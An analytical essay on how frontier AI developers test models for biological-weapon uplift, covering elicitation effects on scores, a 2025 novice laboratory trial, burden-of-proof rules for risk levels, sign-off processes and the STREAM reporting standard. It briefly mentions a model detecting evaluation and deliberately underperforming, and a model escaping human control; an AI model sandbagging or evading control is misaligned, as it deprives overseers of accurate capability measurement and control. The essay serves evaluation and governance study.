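Ho and Berg seem right about high scores. But Stein-Perlman's complaint about bad testing casts doubt on low scores too, since a low score is reassuring only if the tester drew out the model's best performance. The table shows how much the same model's scores can change with the test conditions.

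| Model and test | One score | Another score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, virology | 59% | 35% | Pick one correct answer, or find all of them |
| OpenAI's o3, virology | 59% | 44% | Pick one correct answer, or find all of them |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | One attempt, or several |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, AI research | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic's testing, or METR's |
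| A Meta model, one set of cyber tests | 5% | 100% | Meta's testing, or other researchers' |

### One model, several scores

The Claude Sonnet 3.6 scores come from part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. When Anthropic ran these tasks, Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had already tested Sonnet 3.6 and got 0.51. The two testers' scores for the same model therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the difference between the two models in Anthropic's tests.

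Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, and says Anthropic should have explained the difference even if it had a good reason. Anthropic's scores might still correctly show that Sonnet 3.7 was slightly better than Sonnet 3.6. They are much weaker evidence that either model was far from being able to do research, because a different set-up had more than doubled Sonnet 3.6's score.

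Meta's case is more extreme: when other researchers repeated some of its cyber tests with better elicitation, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still doesn't think the model was dangerous. He thinks Meta reached the right verdict, but the tests it relied on had not ruled anything out.

The number of attempts can also affect the score. Suppose Google DeepMind's score were a plain success rate, and its model had a 15% chance of success each time it tried any of the tasks. With eight attempts at each task, it would succeed at least once on about 73% of them, since 1 − 0.85⁸ = 0.73. But if the model always succeeded at 15% of the tasks and never at the others, extra attempts wouldn't raise its score. A jump from 0.15 to 0.72 therefore suggests that the model could do much of the work, but only occasionally, which the first score didn't show.

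An ability that a model shows only occasionally can still matter, because it may soon become reliable. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at each task and count the task as passed if any attempt succeeded, because it expected that a model that passed 10% of the time could easily become much better. But in the reports that Stein-Perlman reviewed, both Anthropic and OpenAI allowed only one attempt at AI research tasks.

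According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a test score is usually a lower bound on a model's ability. A user with time and money could probably get more out of a model than a standard test run does. A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, and the essay says nobody has conclusively solved this problem.

A score can also be too high, most obviously when the answers have leaked into the training data and the model has memorised them. Test makers keep some questions private to detect this. Testers should therefore look for leaked answers before accepting a surprisingly high score, and try better tools and prompts before accepting a surprisingly low one. The second check is more important when judging whether a model is safe, because SecureBio considers wrongly clearing a dangerous model far worse than wrongly suspecting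 a harmless one.

### Two models, one score

Test conditions can also hide a difference between models, as the easier virology format did with o1 and o3. When only one answer is correct, a model can often find it by ruling out the others, even if it understands the problem poorly. An invented example shows why the harder format separates models better. Suppose each question has four statements and a model must judge all of them correctly to get the mark. A model that judges 77% of statements correctly would get 0.77⁴, or 35%, of the questions right, while one that judges 81.5% correctly would get 0.815⁴, or 44%. A difference of under five points on single statements becomes nine points on whole questions.

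Reed and colleagues suspect that the easier format was saturated, meaning that models could not score much higher. That is possible, but 59% would be a strangely low ceiling. Ho and Berg thought a ceiling of around 50% implausible for this test because its makers had reviewed the questions so extensively. Chance could also explain part of the tie. OpenAI's report on o3 gives no margin of error for this test, so readers can't tell how large a difference between the two models the test could have missed.

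Multiple-choice tests are not always too easy. Ho and Berg report that models did better on the virology questions when answering in their own words than when picking out every correct statement from a list.

Even a test that separates models well can't show whether their scores are high in absolute terms. Google DeepMind published no expert scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers could see that the model had improved on earlier ones but not that it had matched or beaten experts, allowing for the margin of error. A score below the experts' is the natural basis for ruling out risk, as Reed and colleagues point out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was no longer below theirs. Google DeepMind could still have had other good reasons for its verdict, but readers couldn't know that it needed them.

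The human score also has to come from the same version of the test as the model's. In the easier format, OpenAI compared o3's 59% with an expert average of 40%, a ratio of about 1.5. In the harder format, o3 scored 44% and the experts 22.1%, a ratio of 2.0. Dividing o3's easier-format score by the experts' harder-format score would give a meaningless ratio of 2.7.

Comparing a model with experts doesn't show how much it would help an amateur, and the biology thresholds are mostly about amateurs. Even if a model can answer a virologist's question better than another virologist could, a beginner might not know what to ask it or notice when the answer was wrong.

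### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, ran the largest direct test of this in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Google DeepMind used the first results in its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the full results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus.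 They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is far from statistically significant, and a significant difference was unlikely with only nine completions in total. On its own, this comparison is compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

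The results for single tasks were more favourable to AI, with the AI group succeeding more often on four of the five. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but it just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant.

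Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all, and only a small chance that the uplift was more than 2.6 times. This analysis makes better use of the data, but it deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers did not plan it in advance.

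The top of this range is just below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable for Claude Opus 4. However, the range applies to single tasks. If AI multiplied somebody's chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply their chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. The trial showed no sign of this. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gave an uplift of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Perhaps the same capable people tended to succeed at every task, with or without AI.

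The trial was also much less sensitive than its designers had intended, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. The designers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete them. Experts and experienced forecasters, asked separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

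The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. The researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That could matter outside a study, where people wouldn't have to stop after eight weeks.

### What the trial means for benchmarks

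o3 had outperformed 94% of experts on virology questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's authors. Access to o3 and several models of similar ability still gave novices little or no help in finishing the trial's laboratory work. This strongly supports Ho and Berg's claim that high scores are ambiguous. A developer can't infer from an expert-level benchmark score that its model would help an amateur complete a laboratory procedure.

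Hong and colleagues give two main explanations. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, and novices don't know how to phrase their questions that way when something goes wrong. The second is that people may have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although models can often identify the problem from one. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much.

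The participants seem to have been disappointed as well. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think AI was helping them less, while the internet group increasingly thought it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean, which is hard to explain in text.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio and their colleagues at RAND, a research institute, dispute that hands-on skill was the real barrier and that better models wouldn't change much. They reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked closely at one task in which people had to choose materials and a method at a computer before doing any laboratory work.

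The original analysis suggests a success rate of 21% for the practical work, but the rate could be as high as 41%. The lower figure comes from the 56 people in the AI group who had asked for the right materials, 12 of whom completed the task. Many of the 56, however, had asked for several sets of materials, and only some of those sets were right. From the notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

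The reanalysis acknowledges that the other participants might have failed at the bench anyway. It also covers only one task, and SecureBio makes biology benchmarks, so the company has some stake in showing that models' knowledge matters. Still, the notebooks are good evidence that many people went wrong before they needed any practical skill. The models often gave them bad advice, especially in response to poorly worded questions, and they followed it.

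Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but so far it is based on better answers from models, not better results from people. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial could have exaggerated the danger in other ways. Participants got a working laboratory and all the materials they needed, and they never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. The researchers also simplified some of the tasks. Ho and Berg warned in 2025 that laboratory trials could both overstate and understate the danger, and this one may well have done both.

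### Newer trials

AI seems to help novices far more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The laboratory estimate was 1.42 times, but it concerns completed procedures rather than correct answers, so the ratio between the two figures means little. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial with novices could understate the uplift relevant to CB-1 and OpenAI's High level, which both concern people with some technical background.

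In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, mostly recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. The participants wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts marked the plans without knowing who had used a model.

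Some participants planned with the model from the start, some had only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model on a second day. This let the researchers separate the model's help in starting a plan from its help in improving one, which other trials don't distinguish. A model might be good at one and poor at the other.

The plans written with the model sometimes scored as highly as an expert teacher's instructions. But the researchers confirmed a material uplift, meaning a statistically significant improvement of meaningful size over public sources, only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore give expert-level instructions without making its users much more capable than they would be with a search engine. The study assessed written plans, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's uplift trial. Its result also points to a gap in the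 current frameworks, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for radiological weapons.

An uplift figure is still not a measure of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They expected risk to rise less than skill, presumably because few people want to cause an outbreak and those who do would need more than skill. These are opinions, not measurements. However, the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, so the trial may have settled some of their disagreement.

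None of these studies is a substitute for a laboratory trial using current models. SecureBio considers the 2025 trial the only sufficiently large study of real-world uplift so far. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. The post for METR therefore proposes running a new trial about every six months and using benchmarks to assess models released in between.

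Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat than trials, but not always cheaper to make. According to the same post, the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, and models beat most benchmarks within months, so developers have to keep buying new ones. To be useful between trials, a benchmark would have to predict how much a model helps people in a laboratory. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", after the blood tests that doctors use to estimate whether a vaccine will protect someone.

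The reanalysis of the 2025 trial suggests one possible test, which is to ask a new model the badly worded questions that novices actually asked and check whether it answers correctly. A low score would be reassuring because wrong answers to such questions are known to have misled people. To find out what a high score means, somebody would have to rerun the trial with the new model and see whether more people finished.

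## Who must prove what when the evidence is undecided

Expert-level test scores and a laboratory trial with novices have not settled whether a leading model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer still has to assign a risk level, and in doing so it sets the burden of proof by treating the model as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous, or the reverse.

A precautionary classification, where the developer assigns the higher level because it can't rule the ability out, puts the burden on safety.

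### Four statements that are easy to confuse

A developer can write that a model has a dangerous ability, that it may have the ability, that tests have shown it lacks the ability, or that the company is treating the model as if it had the ability. Further testing could overturn most of these claims. But the last describes a decision by the company, so it stays true whatever the model can do.

Anthropic has used several of these forms for CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely" crossed the threshold. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that the company concluded Claude Mythos 5 had met it. But for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote only that it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, and it used nearly the same words for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Calling all four "CB-1 models"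 would correctly describe how Anthropic handles them but overstate the evidence for at least two.

"Below the threshold" can mean that tests have shown a model lacks an ability, or only that nobody has shown the model has it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This is reassuring only to the extent that the company had established what its most capable model could do.

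### The same evidence, two levels

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, now have the same model and test results, and agree there is a 20% chance that the model has the dangerous ability. Alder raises the level only if the chance is above 50%. Birch keeps the lower level only if the chance is below 5%. Alder therefore assigns the lower level and Birch the higher one, though neither has misread the tests. They would disagree in the same way about any model for which they put the chance between 5% and 50%.

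Either rule can be reasonable, depending on how much harm each mistake does. Let *M* be the harm if a dangerous model stays at the lower level, and *F* the harm from guarding a harmless model as if it were dangerous (delay, expense, and refusals to answer legitimate biologists). If the chance of danger is *p*, the expected harm is *p* × *M* from keeping the lower level and (1 − *p*) × *F* from raising it. Raising the level does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

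Alder's 50% rule is right if missing a dangerous model is as bad as a false alarm, and Birch's 5% rule is right if it is 19 times as bad. When the chance that a model is dangerous is 20%, the developer should raise the risk level if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Four times seems a very low estimate for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, so Birch's rule is easier to defend in biology. Alder's might suit some cyber abilities, where the safeguards would also hinder people trying to find and fix flaws.

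The rule also determines which tests are worth running. The invented Bench Repair test was good at ruling danger out, because 98% of dangerous models scored above the cut-off, compared with half of harmless ones. Starting from a 20% chance of danger, a score below the cut-off would lower the chance to about 1%, and a score above it would raise the chance to about 33%. The test could therefore persuade Birch to use the lower level, but no result could change Alder's verdict. The invented laboratory trial, in which amateurs succeeded with 40% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones, was better at confirming danger. Success would raise the chance from 20% to about 91% and persuade Alder, while failure would lower it only to about 13%, which wouldn't satisfy Birch.

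If nobody runs tests, Alder can keep its model at the lower level indefinitely. Birch has to keep its model at the higher level until it pays for a test good enough to clear the model. The incentive to test less, which Ho and Berg pointed out, is therefore stronger for Alder than for Birch.

Outsiders who see only the two levels can't tell whether Alder has a rule. It might demand proof of danger when its safeguards aren't ready and be cautious when they are, and each decision would look principled on its own. Anterola and colleagues make the related point that a company can use thresholds nobody can audit to justify how fast it deploys a model, while claiming to keep commitments similar to its competitors'. If Alder published its rule, outsiders could at least check whether it gave the same level to two models it was equally unsure about.

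Even if nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, a rough figure is enough to show where Alder and Birch disagree, because they would still disagree if the estimate were 10% or 40%. The rule doesn't have to be a number, as long as it specifies what happens in case of doubt.

### The reasons developers gave

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had a rule like Birch's but without the number. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the 2024 policy, which let the company keep its ASL-2 protections only after a report had made "an affirmative case" that the capability threshold was sufficiently far away. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had the capability, so the policy required the stricter protections. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic was still working out whether the model had passed the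 threshold when it was released.

Anthropic handled its doubts about automated AI research differently. It had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the lower AI-research threshold, but it still classified the model as below that threshold. Anthropic therefore didn't have to write the safety explanation that its old policy required for models above it. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

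In this case Anthropic did roughly what the higher classification would have required, but kept the lower one. It may have been more confident about Opus 4.6 than it had been about Opus 4. But it gave no estimate for either, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard of proof.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without "definitive evidence" of the ability, mainly to be ready for more capable updates. Under Alder's rule, the lack of evidence would have been a reason to keep the lower level. OpenAI's choice still makes sense, because a company that will need the safeguards in a few months anyway loses little by applying them now. If Alder judged a false alarm to be only a fifth as bad for this reason, its cut-off would fall from 50% to about 17%, and it would raise the level for a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous.

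But OpenAI's reason has more to do with its next models than with GPT-5, so it doesn't show how OpenAI would classify a model with equally inconclusive evidence but no planned successor. The same is true of any company that has already built its safeguards. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same biology protections as Opus 5, and extending protections to one more model presumably takes much less work than developing them. As precaution gets easier, more models will end up at the higher level, and readers will learn less about each model from its level.

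In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident about CB-1, one of its two biology thresholds, and that a literal reading of the other, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, would already cover many models.

A precautionary classification is sensible for CB-1, where the doubt is mostly about what the model can do. For CB-2, the doubt is about what the threshold means. Its wording at the time covered models that could "significantly help" teams backed by experts. Two people could agree that a model saved such a team three months of work and still disagree about whether that was significant. If Anthropic had also taken the precautionary approach here and applied the wording literally, it would have put many models at CB-2, and the level would no longer have distinguished the most dangerous ones.

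Anthropic must therefore have been reading the threshold more narrowly than it was written, in a way outsiders could not apply. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the May 2026 wording for narrowing the threshold. The new wording is narrower in one respect, but a narrow threshold that the company applies as written is easier to check than a broad one that it interprets more narrowly.

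At CB-2, the burden of proof now seems to fall on showing that a model is dangerous. Under its current policy, Anthropic will discuss whether it believes it has crossed each threshold, but it no longer has to make an affirmative case that it hasn't. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the new policy, with less emphasis on fixed rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

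This matters because CB-2 is hard to test. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises the company for relying on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026, in the card for Opus 4.8. gentic.news argues that this measurement gap biases verdicts towards "not crossed". That is right if the company needs proof of danger before it raises the level, but under Birch's rule the gap would bias verdicts towards "crossed". The gentic.news article suggests intermediate warning levels, similar to Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, at which weaker evidence would be enough to prompt some response.

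A false alarm at CB-2 would place fairly little burden on Anthropic, which weakens one argument it could make for the higher standard of proof there. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt precautions against opportunistic theft for CB-1 and security roughly at SL4, the second-highest level on a scale devised by RAND, for CB-2. However, it doesn't commit itself to SL4. It plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and gentic.news reports that it introduced protections for both thresholds with Mythos 5. A mistaken "not crossed" would therefore also change Anthropic's own precautions less than readers might expect, though it could still mislead governments and other companies.

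### Who signs off

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which matters a great deal when a literal reading would cover too many models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, see the report and the internal feedback after the two executives approve the report. They must approve it only if the company's case depends heavily on comparing its models' risks with those of other developers' models.

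OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework divides the work similarly. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve its response plans. At all three companies, people who work for the company that wants to release the model decide how much doubt to accept.

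Readers rarely learn whether anyone disagreed. The card for o3 gives the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion but not whether its members were unanimous. At Anthropic, internal criticism goes to the executives, the board and the trust, but the policy doesn't require the company to publish it. At least 200 employees must get the unredacted report, whereas until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance got it. Employees can anonymously report breaches of the policy, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. But an employee who puts the chance of danger at 40% when the executives put it at 4% isn't reporting a breach, so the channel doesn't clearly cover this kind of dissent.

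Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days and to explain where they disagree with its main claims. But it has to arrange a review only if it has heavily redacted the report and has concluded that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below that threshold, it doesn't have to arrange the review that might have caught the mistake. The trust can ask for a review at any time, which partly fills this gap.

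Anthropic has also sought reviews that weren't required. For its *Pilot Risk Report* (2025), it showed all the redacted text to METR and to an internal Stress-Testing Team, and edited the report in response to their reviews. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for expected changes to the report, so readers can see what METR thought of the version it first received.

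### Whether safeguards make the level unimportant

One could argue that the burden of proof matters little if every leading developer guards its models as though they were dangerous, because the safeguards would protect the public whatever risk level the models were assigned. Stein-Perlman observed in 2025 that companies had begun to argue this way. They had previously said that their models lacked dangerous biological abilities, but within about three months Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might have them, and that filters and security would prevent misuse.

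The argument is partly right. Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm for Birch, but Birch already has voluntary safeguards at the lower level that would prevent 90% of the harm. A miss is then only 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cut-off rises from 5% to about 34%. Birch could reasonably leave a model with a 20% chance of danger at the lower level. If the safeguards prevented only half of the harm, the cut-off would be about 10%, and Birch should still raise the level. A company that relies less on its classification therefore has a greater need to show how well its safeguards work.

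In 2025 the evidence for this was uneven. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust, though not a complete case for safety. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters. He found the companies' security claims weaker. OpenAI didn't specify which attackers it could keep out, and Google DeepMind claimed only the second of RAND's five security levels, which he considered too low to prevent misuse of the models of the time.

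Anthropic claimed more, but it had changed its security standard eight days before it released Opus 4 under it. After the change, the company no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal the weights, and that misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from a way around the filters than from theft. Stein-Perlman suspected that the company couldn't meet the old standard, and both explanations may be true.

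A company can classify a model as dangerous and still leave a large gap in its safeguards. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million of its contractors' chats from May 2025, when the company introduced the filters, until April 2026. This doesn't show that any contractor misused a model.

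Safeguards that suit one level may be too weak for the next. Anthropic's recommendations for CB-1 address individuals and relatively small teams, while those for CB-2 address well-funded groups that could put far more effort into getting around a filter or stealing the weights. A company that wrongly places a model below CB-2 therefore can't count on protections designed for CB-1 to make up for the mistake.

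### Risk relative to competitors

A company can also keep a model's risk level the same but change the safeguards that level requires. OpenAI's framework says the company could reduce the safeguards it requires at High if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that people who want to cause harm could use the other model anyway, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's model would prevent less harm.

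Williams and colleagues at GovAI found that, in October 2025, at least six companies' frameworks allowed such comparisons. In some of these frameworks, a competitor's model can affect whether a model reaches the threshold at all.

| Company | What another company's model can affect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The safeguards required at High or Critical |
| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | The safeguards required above a threshold |
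| Google DeepMind | The recommended level of security |
| Meta | Whether a model counts as critical, since the harm must be impossible without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | The assessment of whether a model has a dangerous ability, and at what level |
| Amazon | Possibly whether a model crosses the threshold, which depends on uplift over existing tools |

OpenAI's conditions require it to rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it could still end up only slightly more careful than the company that is.

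Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could make these judgements reliably. It would have to know what the other model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how attackers would respond. Attackers might not know that the riskier model exists, or might find it hard to switch to. They might also get more from using two models together than from either alone. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second, independent model with the same chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%.

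Small increases can also add up. If five companies in turn each accept a 5% increase in the total risk, because each considers 5% too little to matter, the total rises by about 28%.

Under Anthropic's current policy, if the company considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors with a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, it also promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it promises to match them. Both promises depend on evidence about other companies, which Anthropic admits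 it will often lack.

Precautionary classifications make that evidence harder to interpret. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it hadn't established whether the model had passed the threshold, so a competitor could hardly have known. A competitor that saw only the stricter protections might have taken them as proof that a model with the dangerous ability was already on the market. If it also thought its own safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's, it might have used Anthropic's caution as a reason to relax them.

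## Reporting standards that would let outsiders check the judgement

Anthropic said in its announcement about Claude Opus 4 that the stricter protections were a precaution, but readers couldn't check from the announcement whether the precaution was justified. Developers need to report enough information for outsiders to check such judgements.

The developer has to state its claim, for example that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or only that nobody has shown the model has it. It also has to report its evidence and test conditions, the rule it used to get from the evidence to the claim, and which results would make it withdraw the claim. Some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish, so someone outside the company has to be able to check it.

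An outsider can check a judgement without agreeing with it. Alder, one of the two invented developers, keeps its model at the lower risk level unless the model is more likely than not to have the dangerous ability. If Alder published this rule along with its test results, a biologist who thought the rule reckless could still confirm that Alder had followed it. The biologist and Alder could then argue about the rule itself.

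### What STREAM requires

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) turns most of these requirements into a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups. It covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues, including staff of GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford, published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

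| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how; what a score would rule in or out; a sample question |
| Test construction and marking | 9 | Number and format of questions; who wrote the answer key; how people or a model marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and other methods |
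| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores; margin of error; results under other conditions |
| Comparison scores | 5 | Who the human test-takers were and how they did, or why there were none and what to compare with instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The verdict; what would have changed it; expected progress; time for review; disagreements |

In practice, at most 23 of the 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some apply only if people marked the answers and others only if a model did. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and one point for meeting the fuller version. McCaslin and colleagues think a report allows independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies.

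The report itself also has to include this information. A developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper, because readers who look them up may misread them. Anyone who looked up the experts' score on the virology test, for example, could easily have compared scores from two different answer formats.

Under one criterion, the developer must at least state whether a test score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For full credit, it must also state which scores would count as such evidence, explain why, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. If the test played little part in the verdict, the developer can say so instead. Anthropic could have done this for Claude Opus 4, because readers couldn't tell which of its ten biology evaluations had determined the verdict.

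McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a developer that registers, in advance, a cut-off of 60%, which is what science undergraduates score. A lower score would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, but a higher score would be only minor evidence of that ability, and the developer would have to test further.

Cut-offs for single tests don't show how a developer combines the results, so another criterion covers its overall conclusion. The developer must state what evidence would have significantly changed that conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues call this falsification. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered these conditions beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outsider.

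In their sample answer, the developer would raise the risk level if at least three of these five conditions held:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices gain at least 30 percentage points from using it.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests find a major increase in threat in at least four scenarios.
- Most of an expert panel thinks that the model needs stricter safeguards.

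In Anthropic's uplift trial, participants using Claude Opus 4 averaged 38 points more than the control group, which would have met the condition on novices. Those using Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 17 points more, which would not have met it.

A developer that registers conditions in advance can later depart from them. Under STREAM, Anthropic could still have discounted the computational biology tasks that turned out to be flawed, as long as it acknowledged that it had changed its interpretation.

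Developers must also report how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that in past releases staff sometimes had only hours or days. In their sample answer, the team has two weeks to discuss the results, and the company releases the model ten days later. A long review can still be careless, but reporting the time lets readers spot very short reviews, which are a warning sign.

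The last interpretation criterion requires the developer to report whether any notable uncertainty or disagreement arose. For full credit, it must also summarise the dispute and explain how it was handled. In the sample answer, three of eight team members object to the verdict. An outside panel supports the majority by two votes to one, and the company's leaders keep the risk level but agree to retest the model sooner. A developer with no uncertainty or disagreement to report must say so and outline what it would have done if any had arisen.

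Reporting notable disagreements would have filled a gap in OpenAI's report on o3. But the company decides which disagreements are notable, and outsiders would rarely learn about the ones it left out.

None of the 28 criteria directly covers the burden of proof. Readers can partly infer it from the falsification conditions. If only very strong results would have raised the risk level, the developer was waiting for proof of danger. But a developer could meet the whole standard without adding the one sentence needed to state how sure it had to be before assigning a risk level.

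### The same result reported twice

Suppose Alder reports its result the way a typical system card would:

> Our new model scored 60% on Bench Repair, a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It scored higher than our previous model but does not yet give novices consistent help. We have kept it at the lower risk level.

Readers can't tell from this whether 60% is a good score, what score would have worried Alder, or whether the test could have shown that the model was safe. Following STREAM, Alder would write something closer to the entry below. (The details are invented too, and a complete entry would be longer.)

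| Group | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | This test concerns amateurs trying to make a known weapon. We decided before testing that 80% would be strong evidence that the model could guide them. A lower score is not strong evidence that it couldn't. We attach one question of average difficulty, with the name of the organism removed. |
| Test construction and marking | We used all 100 questions, which ask for short written answers. Two microbiologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. Three biologists marked each answer without knowing whether a person or the model had written it, and they usually agreed. |
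| Elicitation | We tested a version of the released model that does not refuse harmful requests. It could search the web and had one attempt at each question. |
| Model performance | The model scored 60% in a single run (95% confidence interval: 50% to 69%). When we allowed ten attempts and counted any success, it scored 82%. |
| Comparison scores | Twelve virologists averaged 52%. They had internet access but no AI, and up to 30 minutes for each question. |
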